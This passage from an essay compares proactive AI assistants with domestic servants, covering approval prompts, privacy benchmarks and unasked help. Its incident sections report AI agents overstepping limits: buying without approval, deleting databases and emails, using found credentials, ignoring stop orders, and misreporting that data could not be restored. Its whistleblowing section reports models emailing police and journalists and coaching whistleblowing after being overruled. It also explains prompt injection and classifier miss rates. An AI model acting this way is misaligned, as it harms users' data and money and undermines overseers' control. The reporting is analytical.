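Meta's Muse, which Siegler describes as sometimes proposing actions to its users, also works on its own computer in the cloud.

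The providers had decided much of this before their assistants became proactive. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* described a browsing agent, released in January 2025, that was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email and to decline banking transactions. Operator worked on tasks people gave it, but a dot can also come up with its own, so the user may first hear of a task when the approval request arrives. Caswell, who tested dots for *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* in Tom's Guide, is happy for an assistant to find a better internet deal but sees "a big difference" between that and signing up for it.

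Permissions also differ in how long they last, which the table does not show. Once a user approves a dot's login to a website, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, like a servant who has been lent a key. To end that access early, the user has to clear the dot's cookies for the site, which Xcelcor recommends learning how to do. A user can also choose "Always allow" for opening new websites, although OpenAI advises against it. Duet's users must approve each payment separately.

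Anthropic also lets an instruction serve as approval in some cases. Pogorelec reports that if a user tells Duet to send her medical details to a clinic, that can count as the explicit consent Duet needs to share them. This is sensible, because the user has already made the decision. But Duet should never send passwords, full bank account numbers or government identification numbers, even if she asks it to. These limits protect her from people who try to trick her into asking, though they will sometimes annoy her when she has a good reason to ask.

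Both companies put a second check between the assistant and the action, partly because a web page or email may contain hidden instructions (prompt injection). A stranger could trick a footman in a similar way by telling him that his master had sent for the silver. In Duet, the approval card and the automated check are outside the model that does the work, so nothing the model reads can approve the request on the user's behalf. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections reduce the risk from hidden instructions but do not eliminate it.

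Users can also inspect the work afterwards. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a new activity view where they can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's tasks. This resembles Beeton's account book, but the user can read it while the assistant is still spending. Xcelcor suggests opening it once a week, though it is unclear whether many people will.

### Approving without reading

An approval step protects users only if they read the request. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" because people who get too many requests start tapping through them without reading. Pogorelec quotes the company as saying it will keep adjusting how often Duet requests approval.

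In a March 2026 engineering article on a feature called auto mode, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, approved 93% of permission requests. We can't tell from this figure alone how carefully users read the requests. If 93% of the requests were harmless and users read every word, the approval rate would also be 93%. A better test would be to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they catch.

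Still, when nearly every request is harmless, people are tempted to approve them without reading them properly, because reading takes longer and seldom changes the answer. Mistresses were similarly tempted to approve a trusted housekeeper's accounts without checking them.

Asking less often may therefore make people more careful. The cook's morning menu gathered the day's decisions into one list, and Duet's morning brief could do something similar for errands that can wait, though not for a payment due in ten minutes. More specific requests also help. Duet's card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. A user who sees "Send this email to Anna Schmidt" instead of "Allow email access?" has a chance to notice that it is the wrong Anna.

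Anthropic also has software block some actions so that people have fewer to consider. Auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those that can go ahead and those that should not. Anthropic uses the same safeguard in Duet.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator found a dozen and bought them for $31.43, including delivery and charges, although it was supposed to get his approval before submitting an order. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had fallen short. A kitchen maid could have made the same mistake if her mistress had sent her only to ask the price of eggs. The family would have had to pay the grocer, at least if it usually paid for what she bought on credit. Operator could spend Fowler's money because it used an account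 with a saved card.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases agents experiment on from those customers use.

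In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. By her account, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the agent began deleting her messages in bulk and continued after she told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. News reports put the loss at more than 200 emails.

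Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. Her real inbox was much larger. An agent replaces older text with a summary when its working memory fills up, and Yue believed that the instruction to wait had been lost this way. She called trusting the agent a beginner's mistake. It was an easy one to make, because the trial had shown that the agent could follow the instruction while it remained in memory.

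Two months later, Jer Crane, a company founder, said that a coding agent from Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model, had deleted his firm's entire production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The agent's access was as much to blame as its judgment. Crane said it had found a digital key in an unrelated file. Someone had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data.

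Lambert argues that in such cases "the control and the actor live in the same location". An instruction in a prompt is just more text in the model's input, and the model may lose track of it or give other text more weight. Lambert built a personal assistant whose surrounding software requires confirmation regardless of the model's output. The mistress's locked tea caddy was a similar control, since it didn't depend on the servant's judgment. A confirmation step would have saved Yue's emails, provided that she read the request, and an access key with narrower permissions would have saved the database.

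All four accounts come from people who publicised what happened to them, and three involve unusually eager experimenters. They are good evidence of how agents can fail, but not of how often an ordinary user's assistant does.

### How often it happens

Providers have measured this in a few settings. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks and reported the results in its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. This version made 13 errors that could have harmed the user or someone else. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible or potentially serious, such as emailing the wrong person or putting the wrong date on a medication reminder. OpenAI estimated that confirmation requests and other safeguards reduced the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked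 for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

Those figures describe a product from January 2025, and today's models are far more capable. They are also more persistent in completing tasks, which can make overreach worse. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model was at times too willing to take risky actions without asking. In one case, it needed access to a code repository, found a digital key that belonged to another user, and used it. In other tests, when asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it.

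Duet runs on a later model, Opus 5.5, and also has the classifier. In its March article, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would block an agent that takes 500 harmless steps in a day about twice.

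Whether it is acceptable for the classifier to miss one overreach in six depends on what it replaces. It is a large improvement for some programmers, who had been switching off permission requests altogether, but it would be worse for someone who reads every request. In Duet, a person must still approve any payment the classifier lets through.

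## What servants knew and whom they told

Keys and account books limited what servants could do in a house, but did little to limit what they found out. Servants could learn private things just by doing their work. The housemaid who made the beds knew who had slept in them. A lady's maid who had to let out dresses might realise that her mistress was pregnant before the husband heard the news.

Employers had to give up some privacy to get the help. Sherman's hotels, for example, had to record guests' illnesses to choose suitable gifts. *The Dialogical Servant* (Eales 2020), a thesis based on nineteenth-century servants' letters and interviews with staff in elite British homes today, describes relations that are "deeply intimate yet also indisputably economic". A servant who knew more than anyone else about an employer's marriage might leave at Michaelmas for better wages.

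### Gossip and testimony

Servants had plenty of chances to talk. Coachmen and footmen waited together for hours outside parties, visiting valets and maids ate with the host's servants, and a maid who changed jobs took with her what she knew about her previous employers. Hardly anyone wrote this talk down, so it is hard to say how many secrets it spread. Employers worried about it, as Swift's joke about servants trading their masters' secrets suggests. They also benefited from it, since a mistress might hear from her maid that the neighbours' excellent cook was unhappy and might be willing to leave.

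Court clerks wrote down what servants knew. The historian Lawrence Stone studied English marriage suits in *Road to Divorce* (1990) and *Broken Lives* (1993), and found that servants were among the most important witnesses to adultery. The law made this almost inevitable, because a husband needed other people's evidence of the affair. Before 1857, he could ask a church court for a separation, and he could sue his wife's lover for damages in an action called criminal conversation. The church courts did not accept a confession alone, because couples might collude, and neither the spouses nor the lover could give evidence in the damages suit.

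Servants who testified about adultery had seldom seen the act itself. They described locked doors, rumpled beds and hair powder on a sofa. A maid who checked her mistress's dresses for mud every morning could tell a court which night her mistress had been out in wet weather.

Some servants went looking for proof of adultery. In December 1769, Lord Grosvenor's butler and several other men broke into a room at an inn in St Albans and found Lady Grosvenor with the Duke of Cumberland, the king's brother. A jury awarded Lord Grosvenor £10,000 in damages the following year, so from his point of view the butler had served him well.

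Other servants had a harder choice. A lady's maid took her orders from the wife, but the husband usually paid her wages. If she kept the affair secret, he might dismiss her without a reference. If she told him and the couple reconciled, she would probably lose her job anyway. Both sides bribed and coached witnesses, so the depositions are better evidence of what servants could have known than of what happened in a particular bedroom.

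### Memoirs and contracts

Elizabeth Keckley bought her freedom from slavery and became dressmaker and confidante to Mary Lincoln, the American president's wife. In *Behind the Scenes* (1868), Keckley tried to defend Mary Lincoln against people who had mocked her for selling her old clothes. But the book also included Mary Lincoln's private letters, and the friendship ended.

Marion Crawford was governess to the future Elizabeth II and her sister Margaret for about sixteen years. A governess ranked above the servants, but the family expected the same silence from her. The princesses' mother wrote to Crawford in 1949 that people in positions of confidence had to be "utterly oyster", though she was apparently willing to let Crawford help another writer with some articles anonymously. Crawford published *The Little Princesses* under her own name in 1950. The book describes the girls' lessons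 and toy horses with affection, but the royal family never spoke to her again.

Crawford went on to write a magazine column. It failed in 1955, when she described that year's Trooping the Colour parade and Ascot races as if she had been there, although neither had taken place because of a rail strike.

Victorian employers could punish a talkative servant by refusing to write a reference, then called a "character". Wealthy employers now often ask household staff to sign a confidentiality agreement before they start, and can ask a court to block a book before it is published. In *Attorney General v Barker* (1990), the English Court of Appeal backed a worldwide ban on a book by a former royal employee, who had signed an undertaking not to publish.

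Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any clause in these agreements that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime to the proper authority. A nanny may not know this when she signs, and an employer who underpays her has no reason to tell her.

### Jefferson's dumbwaiters

Employers could also arrange their rooms so that servants heard less. Thomas Jefferson did this with dumbwaiters, which in his time were sets of shelves beside the dining table, not small lifts. According to Monticello's *Dumbwaiters*, he got used to them at small dinner parties in Paris and kept using them as president. Margaret Bayard Smith, who often dined with him, wrote that when he wanted people to talk freely, he had no more than four at the table. Each had a dumbwaiter holding everything they needed for the whole dinner.

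Researching Food History (2024) reprints Smith's explanation that Jefferson believed much domestic and even public discord came from the "mutilated and misconstructed repetition" of table talk by servants, whom she calls "mute but not inattentive listeners". So he worried about misquotation as well as disclosure. His worry was reasonable, because a servant who kept leaving the room to fetch dishes would hear only part of each conversation.

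Jefferson had similar devices built into the walls. The White House Historical Association's *The Working White House* describes a revolving dumbwaiter between the porter's lodge and the dining room of the President's House, and a similar one Senator Thomas Worthington installed at his home in Ohio. At Monticello, Jefferson's plantation house in Virginia, the dining room had a door that turned on its centre, with shelves on one side. Monticello's *A Greater Eye to Convenience* explains that enslaved workers carried the food up a narrow, steep staircase, loaded the shelves and turned the door.

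The people outside the door differed between the two houses. A guest at the President's House listed a French butler and French servants in livery, according to the White House Historical Association. At Monticello, as The Avery Review notes, the dumbwaiters took the place of enslaved attendants. Enslaved people also made some of this furniture, which was meant to keep enslaved attendants out of the room. WVTF's *Prized Jefferson possession returns to his second home* (2024) reports that a brother of Sally Hemings made the dumbwaiter at Poplar Forest, Jefferson's country retreat. This was John, a joiner whom Jefferson held in slavery.

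Jefferson gave up some service in exchange for privacy. With shelves in place of servants, no one was there to watch for empty glasses. Somebody had to guess before the meal what each diner would want, and the diners had to help themselves. This was manageable with four people and a known menu. It may even have suited Roberts's bashful guest, who could take the mustard without asking.

Jefferson's dumbwaiters limited what servants could overhear at dinner, but they didn't protect his most damaging secret. Most historians now accept that he had several children with Sally Hemings, and anyone who lived at Monticello could have suspected it without hearing his dinner conversation. A journalist published the story in 1802, and in 1873 Hemings's son Madison told an Ohio newspaper that Jefferson was his father.

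### The butler who recorded his employer

Liliane Bettencourt was the main shareholder of the cosmetics company L'Oréal. From the late 1990s, she gave several hundred million euros to her friend François-Marie Banier, a photographer and writer. In December 2007, her daughter complained to prosecutors that Banier was exploiting her mother's weakness, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Giesbert et autres c. France* recounts.

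Bettencourt's butler, Pascal Bonnefoy, hid a recorder in the room where she held business meetings and recorded her conversations from May 2009 to May 2010, including many with Patrice de Maistre, who managed her fortune. The European Court of Human Rights' *Société Éditrice de Mediapart et autres c. France* (2021) summarises some of them. De Maistre told her that he would love to buy "the boat of his dreams" with cash from a Swiss account, without her banker or her daughter finding out. He said he was moving her Swiss accounts to other countries. He also said that the French president's legal adviser had told him prosecutors would drop the daughter's complaint, which they did in September 2009.

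The recordings went to the daughter, who gave them to the police on June 10, 2010. The news site Mediapart began publishing extracts four days later, and the authorities reopened the investigation the day after that.

In May 2015, a court in Bordeaux found that Bettencourt had been vulnerable since September 2006 and that everyone who saw her regularly knew it. It sentenced Banier to three years in prison, six months of them suspended, and ordered him to pay her €158 million. On appeal, he got a suspended sentence of four years, and he paid no damages because the parties had settled. The Bordeaux court sentenced de Maistre to 30 months, 12 of them suspended, and he did not appeal. It acquitted Éric Woerth, a former budget minister whose wife had worked for de Maistre. Judges had already dropped the case against the former president, Nicolas Sarkozy.

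Bonnefoy then went on trial with five journalists for invading Bettencourt's privacy. He said he had been trying to help her, The Independent's article *Liliane Bettencourt* reported when the trial opened. The court acquitted all six on January 12, 2016, and an appeal court upheld the verdict on September 21, 2017.

The appeal judges held that Bonnefoy's secret recording met the definition of the offence, but excused him because he had acted out of necessity. Bettencourt had been at serious risk of losing her fortune to people around her, and the recordings had been decisive in establishing the truth. The judges said that in this very particular case he had protected her in spite of herself.

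French courts were stricter about publication. In 2013, an appeal court ordered Mediapart to remove the extracts or pay €10,000 a day for each violation, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the order justified. Mediapart said it had to take down 70 articles.

The case for Bonnefoy is that he had few alternatives. Bettencourt could not protect herself, and the people a butler would normally go to were the ones he suspected. If he had reported the conversation about the boat without a recording, de Maistre could have denied it. According to the appeal court, Bettencourt more or less conceded at the first trial that the recordings had protected her interests.

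But Bonnefoy recorded far more than theft, including evidence of his employer's deafness and memory lapses, and the voices of anyone else who came to talk business. When he started, prosecutors were still considering the daughter's complaint, so he couldn't yet say that they had refused to act. The recordings ended up with one side in a family lawsuit.

Bonnefoy could not have known what he would hear. If the tapes had shown only an old woman being generous to an amusing friend, few people would defend him, though he would have hidden the recorder because of the same suspicions. A rule that allows servants to record their employers also has to apply to servants whose suspicions turn out to be wrong.

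The dates suggest a narrower criticism, which is that Bonnefoy's later recordings are much harder to justify than his first ones. By the end of October 2009, he had recorded the conversation about the boat and another about the Swiss accounts. That was already strong evidence, but he kept recording for more than six months afterward.

### When information goes to the wrong place

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow. For a butler who tells a doctor about his employer's failing memory, they are:

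- the sender (the butler)
- the recipient (the doctor)
- the subject (the employer)
- the type of information (her health)
- the transmission principle, or the terms on which he passes it on (in confidence, so that the doctor can treat her)

Changing the recipient or the terms can turn a proper disclosure into an improper one. A butler betrays his employer if he discloses the same information about her to a newspaper. In Crawford's case, the queen apparently objected to the terms, since she would have allowed Crawford to help with articles anonymously.

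The researchers used this structure to write test cases for AI models. In one, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness. The person asking about it varies between a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger and a journalist, while everything else stays the same. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) separates the recipient's role from the occasion. Sharing is appropriate only if the situation calls for the information and the person asking has a legitimate role in it. A doctor at a card party who asks about a patient's memory has a legitimate role, but the situation doesn't call for the information.

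The theory is better for describing what people expect than for judging whether they are entitled to expect it. Madison Hemings was right to break the norms of Jefferson's household, which protected Jefferson from the people he enslaved.

### How often assistants leak

A proactive assistant may hold a user's mail, medical appointments and bank alerts. *PrivacyBench* (2025) describes how this causes leaks. To keep a conversation coherent, the software repeatedly retrieves old material from the user's chats, emails and purchases and gives it to the model. The system has no built-in way to tell public facts from things said in confidence, whereas a butler who overheard news of an illness through a bedroom door would usually remember how he had learned it.

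Models may also break the rule even when they can answer questions about it correctly. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 test called PrivacyLens, in which models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when asked about privacy. Leading models of the time leaked private information in over 25% of interactions.

*CI-Work* (2026) tested assistants on 125 office tasks. Each task came with four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four sensitive ones that the assistant should have withheld. Including both was sensible, because an assistant that shared nothing would leak nothing but be useless. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may well do better. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, generated the test material and also graded the results.

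An assistant can have a high violation rate without being very careless. If it withholds each sensitive item 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will disclose at least one item in about 19% of tasks that involve four (1 − 0.95⁴).

An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) has a second AI model play a curious recipient, who reads only the assistant's reply and tries to guess something sensitive about the user. Suppose a woman who always orders wine asks for a restaurant booking, and the assistant requests an alcohol-free menu and no soft cheese. The assistant was being considerate, but the restaurant can now guess that she is pregnant. A footman who quietly stopped offering his mistress wine could have revealed a pregnancy to everyone at the table in the same way.

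Even looking something up can disclose information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions her social security number while asking about a tax credit. The assistant finds a page that recommends checking eligibility at a web address that includes the number. Opening that address would send the number to whoever runs the site, so even an assistant that can only read needs rules about what it puts in its requests.

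Much of the private information in a mailbox belongs to other people. A friend who emails the user about a divorce is confiding in the user, and may not know that an assistant reads the mail. *IDP-Bench* tests models on private information that involves several people. Servants' confidentiality agreements raised the same problem, since they protected the employer who drafted them but not necessarily the guests.

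OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several new pages on how a model should use what it knows about a user, including an instruction not to reveal private information. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules.

### Reporting the user

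An assistant with access to somebody's mail may find evidence of a crime. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted on such evidence in tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes the company's description of tests that involved egregious wrongdoing and gave the model control of a computer and an instruction such as "take initiative". In these tests, the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police.

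Developers now say that their models should not do this. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec barred its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A model could not even message a user's colleague on its own initiative to settle a quarrel. Mowshowitz found the 2026 version similar in philosophy and practice. Models should still warn users about a bad decision, then let them decide.

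Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions than when it does what somebody asked. Anthropic accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing could be justified in principle, once Claude has exhausted its other options. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out because it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough and a mistake could do serious harm.

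Training has not fully settled the matter. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude took its concerns to a company's leadership. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said it was an example of "AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical.

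A simple calculation supports the developers' caution. Suppose one user in 10,000 has committed a serious crime that shows up in their mail, and an assistant spots 95% of these cases but wrongly suspects one innocent user in 1,000. Among ten million users, it would correctly report 950 people and falsely accuse about 10,000. Bonnefoy suspected a few people whom he had watched closely, and unlike a model, he could be tried and held responsible if he was wrong.

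In the 2025 rules, OpenAI also said that it used automated monitoring to look for misuse and that, after human review, it might refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an AI agent has at least two masters, its producer and its user. A lady's maid in an adultery suit faced a similar difficulty. The paper also considers reports in the other direction, in which an agent would alert the user that a company was leaking data or going beyond what the user had agreed to. But it warns that attackers could exploit any such reporting channel to get at private information.

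The current rules would do little for a user in Bettencourt's position. An assistant that noticed the payment for the boat could raise it with her, but she might not remember the conversation the next day. It could not tell her daughter on its own initiative. It might help if the user, while she was well, had told the assistant whom to alert about unusually large payments. She would have to choose that person carefully, though, since Bettencourt might have chosen Banier.

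## Why employers and workers resented unasked help

Even a discreet servant could make her employer uncomfortable, because the employer knew how much she had seen. A well-judged kindness was a reminder of how closely she had been watching. Unasked help could also seem presumptuous, or suggest that the person couldn't manage alone. Employers complained about all of this, and servants had much the same complaints about employers who tried to improve their lives.

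### Living under servants' eyes

Nellie Boxall cooked for the novelist Virginia Woolf from 1916 to 1934, and the two women quarrelled throughout. In *A maid of one's own* (Light and Steedman, 2007), Alison Light recalls her shock at how viciously Woolf wrote about Boxall in her diaries, calling her a "mongrel" and then, almost immediately, "poor dear" Nellie. After one bad argument, Boxall ordered Woolf out of her room. Woolf returned to the scene repeatedly in her diary, according to The Dish's *The Upstairs/Downstairs Drama Around Mrs. Dalloway* (2013). The Woolfs owned the room but Boxall lived in it, so each woman could think of the other as the intruder.

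When Woolf and her husband Leonard needed to discuss what to do about Boxall, they walked around the squares of Bloomsbury, where Boxall could not hear them, according to the London Review of Books' *Why we have them I can't think*. Simply Charly's *Mrs Virginia Woolf and the Servants* quotes Woolf calling the absence of the lower classes "a divine relief" when Boxall fell ill.

Some of this was snobbery. Woolf's sister, Vanessa Bell, complained after a holiday on the same floor as her servants that contact with the lower classes was softening her brain (The Christian Science Monitor's *Mrs. Woolf and the Servants*). But Light also thinks that Woolf wanted mothering from the people closest to her, including Boxall, and distrusted it when she got it. If so, better service would not have ended the quarrels and might have made them worse.

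McKinley, writing on American households, describes employers who planned their houses so that servants would not disturb them or pass on lower-class manners to the children. According to The Spectator (2013), maids in grand British houses could leave through doors hidden behind false bookcases, and servants entered rooms without knocking because they counted as "invisible". Such designs kept servants out of sight, but a maid could still see who was in a room before she left it.

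Hotel guests in Sherman's study behaved as if they preferred to be served while they were out of the room. Every evening an attendant went into their rooms to fold back the bedding, close the drapes, fill the ice bucket and leave cookies. Guests liked these small touches and called them "attention to detail". But if they were in the room when the attendant knocked, they almost always asked her to come back later or refused the service. The few who let her and Sherman in stood around awkwardly until she had finished.

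Sherman thinks that guests enjoyed the results of the work but were uncomfortable watching somebody do it. That would explain why they stood around awkwardly, but it explains the refusals less well, since a person in a hotel room at night may simply be half undressed. Some guests also felt that the staff were judging them for asking for too little, and worried that a real luxury guest would have demanded more.

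In a small modern house, the employer may hide from the worker. Karla Steinheimer, a working mother in Los Angeles, told the sociologist Pierrette Hondagneu-Sotelo that even when she felt sick in early pregnancy, she left home by eight on her cleaner's day to avoid the woman's questions. After the baby was born, she hired a nanny and moved her desk from the baby's room to her own bedroom, where she could shut the door. In *Narrating the New World Domestic Order* (Hondagneu-Sotelo, 2006), Hondagneu-Sotelo remarks that the old image of a servant confined to the back kitchen had turned into one of an employer confined to her bedroom.

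A proactive assistant that reads mail between conversations works much like the attendant who folds down the sheet while the guest is at dinner. The user gets the help without seeing it done. The suggestions that Siegler calls "creepy" make the user aware of the assistant, as a knock on the door makes the guest aware of the attendant. Vaguer suggestions would restore the user's comfort, but the assistant would still read just as much, so a provider could make its users feel less watched without giving them any more privacy.

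### Taking liberties

Jenna Proust, a pseudonym for another of Hondagneu-Sotelo's interviewees, employed four women to look after her two children and a 6,700-square-foot house. She completely trusted the judgment of only one, Martha, who bought the right coffee filters and knew that a child on antibiotics shouldn't have an allergy shot. But Martha also noticed that Proust was trying to lose weight, as she was herself, and announced exactly how many pounds she had lost.

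Proust did not want to discuss that subject with Martha. She had come to prefer "more passive people", such as Reina, who was quiet and deferential, though Proust thought her hopeless at dealing with the orthodontist. Proust was giving up some competence to get more distance, which is reasonable if the distance matters enough. She probably could not have had Martha's judgment without Martha's familiarity, because someone who knows a family well enough to buy its coffee filters unprompted is likely to have noticed the diet.

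Employers overstepped too, and workers found it harder to object. Scholars use the term maternalism for an employer's unasked-for care of a worker, which also marks the worker as inferior. *For ever and ever* (Delap, 2011) explains that British mistresses had long been told to treat servants as foster-children. Some servants were only 13 or 14, and a few remembered their employers as real mother figures who put up with their fussiness about food. Others were lonely and homesick, and knew that the mistress was not their mother.

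One of the servants Delap cites got a lace tablecloth from her employers when she married in 1969. It was "not real lace", and she said of the couple, "They thought they were giving you the world". Unlike most relatives who give a disappointing wedding present, the couple also paid her wages.

The best-known study of such gifts is *Between women* (Rollins, 1985). Judith Rollins, an African American sociologist, took cleaning jobs with ten employers in greater Boston and drew on in-depth interviews with twenty employers and twenty domestic workers. She also watched maids at work while posing as their visiting cousin, and held a three-hour discussion with six longtime domestic workers. She concluded from her own jobs that a domestic worker had to act like the person her employer wanted her to be.

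*Relations on the Home Front*, a chapter on Black domestic workers and their white employers that draws on Rollins, describes women who had to seem grateful for gifts from employers that they couldn't use. For one worker, Ellen Samuel, accepting gifts was an extra task. She did not want most of "that junk" but took it because doing so was "part of the job" and made the givers feel kind. Most workers would rather have had a bonus or a raise, and some began telling employers that they didn't "tote", meaning that they would not carry food or cast-offs home.

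Hondagneu-Sotelo counts unasked advice, along with gifts and charity, as a mark of maternalism, in which the employer is always the worker's benefactor. Employers could expect something in return, such as deference or a few extra hours of unpaid work. A worker who ignored the advice risked seeming ungrateful to the person who decided whether she kept her job.

*Examining Roles of Maids, Employers*, a sceptical Los Angeles Times review of Rollins, points out that her interviewees did not seem very angry, though several workers spoke sharply about excessive workloads or old equipment. The employers she interviewed had volunteered, and 18 of the 20 held a graduate degree. Rollins's own employers were mostly easy-going.

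The reviewer is right that these employers were not typical, and we can't tell from the study how common resented gifts were. But the employers' mildness makes the finding about gifts more interesting, because it suggests that employers could be maternalistic without being tyrannical. Susan Tucker, who with a colleague interviewed more than forty women about domestic service in the American South, concluded that some wealthy employers gave presents out of care, and even love. That may well be true, but the employer's feelings don't help a worker who has no polite way to refuse a broken lamp.

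### What workers wanted instead

The sociologist Mary Romero recommends roughly that employers be businesslike and keep to wages and hours. Workers who disliked maternalism might be expected to want this, but Hondagneu-Sotelo found something different for *Doméstica* (2001), her book on Los Angeles. She and her team did 68 in-depth interviews, 37 with employers, 23 with domestic workers, and the rest with lawyers and people from employment agencies. They also surveyed 153 workers at bus stops, in parks and at evening English classes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Offers Complex Portrait of Domestic Workers*.

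Most of the Latina workers wanted more personal contact with their employers. Marisela Ramirez's ideal employer would talk about her own family, ask what Ramirez had done in Mexico, and be considerate of her time. Some women with acceptable pay had left jobs because their employers were so cold. Nannies felt this more strongly than weekly cleaners did, probably because it is odd to sing a family's baby to sleep and then have the parents walk past without a word. (Romero's own research was mainly on cleaners, which may explain much of the disagreement.)

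Hondagneu-Sotelo's explanation is that the workers wanted personalism, a two-way relationship in which each person recognises that the other has her own life and plans. An employer who gives a nanny a bag of old clothes needs to know only her approximate size. An employer who asks about the nanny's plans might learn that she is saving for a course and needs Thursday evenings off.

Blanca Lidia Guardado, a nanny, told the newspaper about employers who offered help properly. They asked whether they should provide her with medical care, and she told them that her husband's cover already included her. If they had bought her a policy without asking, they would have wasted the money, and she would have had to thank them for it.

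The Steinheimers' long-time cleaner often asked them for advice about her credit problems, and they arranged to be out to avoid these requests. Another employer, by contrast, gave a cleaner plenty of advice about her life without being asked.

Maternalism is relevant to assistants that manage a user's health or habits, because the party offering the help may again have more power than the person receiving it. A user who asks for a nightly reminder to go to bed can cancel it. A user has less control if their employer supplies the assistant, as some companies now do by default with OpenAI's dots, and it sends an unrequested reminder after a late night. Unlike the tablecloth, the reminder calls for no gratitude. But an employee may not feel free to ignore a suggestion about sleep if a manager might learn of it, even if the provider never shares such information. An assistant that first asked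 what the user was trying to do would at least avoid recommending an early night to someone with a newborn.

### Good help that wounds

Dora Holtom, who worked as a nanny in the 1930s, took over a nursery where the previous nanny had bullied the mother into giving her daughter a cold bath every day. Holtom thought the mother hadn't "got the guts" to stop it. Delap writes that mothers knew a servant's superior knowledge of children could call their own mothering into question, so a competent nanny was a relief to them but also invited comparison.

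*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) tests whether AI help has this effect at work. The study measured self-threat, the feeling that something challenges one's sense of being good or successful. Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help, and others read that the help came unasked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. In the second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI tool built into PowerPoint. The tool either answered a request, offered to work on ideas and waited for permission, or said it had taken the liberty of drafting the presentation. The table gives the average scores.

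| Helper | Self-threat | Willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint tool, on request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint tool, offering first | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint tool, providing a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

People found unasked help more threatening than requested help from both the colleague and ChatGPT, but the difference was much larger with the colleague. Harari and Amir report the size of the effect as partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in scores that a factor accounts for. Whether the help was unasked accounted for 6.9% of that variation with the colleague and 0.8% with ChatGPT. By a rough calculation from the averages and spreads, if we picked one person at random from each ChatGPT group,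 the one given unasked help would feel more threatened about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With the colleague, it would be about 71%.

The gap was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people found even its requested help more threatening than Taylor's. Harari and Amir suggest that people's pride is protected when they expect to return a colleague's favour one day, which they don't expect to do for ChatGPT.

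The second experiment is more awkward for designers, because offering help first did not reduce the threat. The average threat score was slightly higher for an offer than for a finished draft, though the difference was well within chance. Given the spread of the scores, an offer might still be less threatening by up to about 0.2 points, but a large benefit is unlikely. This makes sense if people feel threatened because someone thinks they need help, since that judgment has already been made by the time they are asked, "Would you like me to proceed?"

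So an approval step protects the user's money and data, but apparently does little for their pride. It is still worth keeping, because a user can decline an unwanted offer but has to write another email to correct one already sent. Even so, a provider should treat an offer as having a downside even when the user can refuse it in a second. A hotel guest can easily ignore an unwanted umbrella, but an unwanted offer to rewrite her speech might hurt her pride.

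All the participants read about an invented situation and had no real deadline. Those who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept help, but the experiments did not vary threat by itself, so something else, such as annoyance at a pop-up, could have partly caused both. The two unasked versions also differed in more than permission, because the offer required the user to upload data, while the draft was ready to use.

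### How it looks to colleagues

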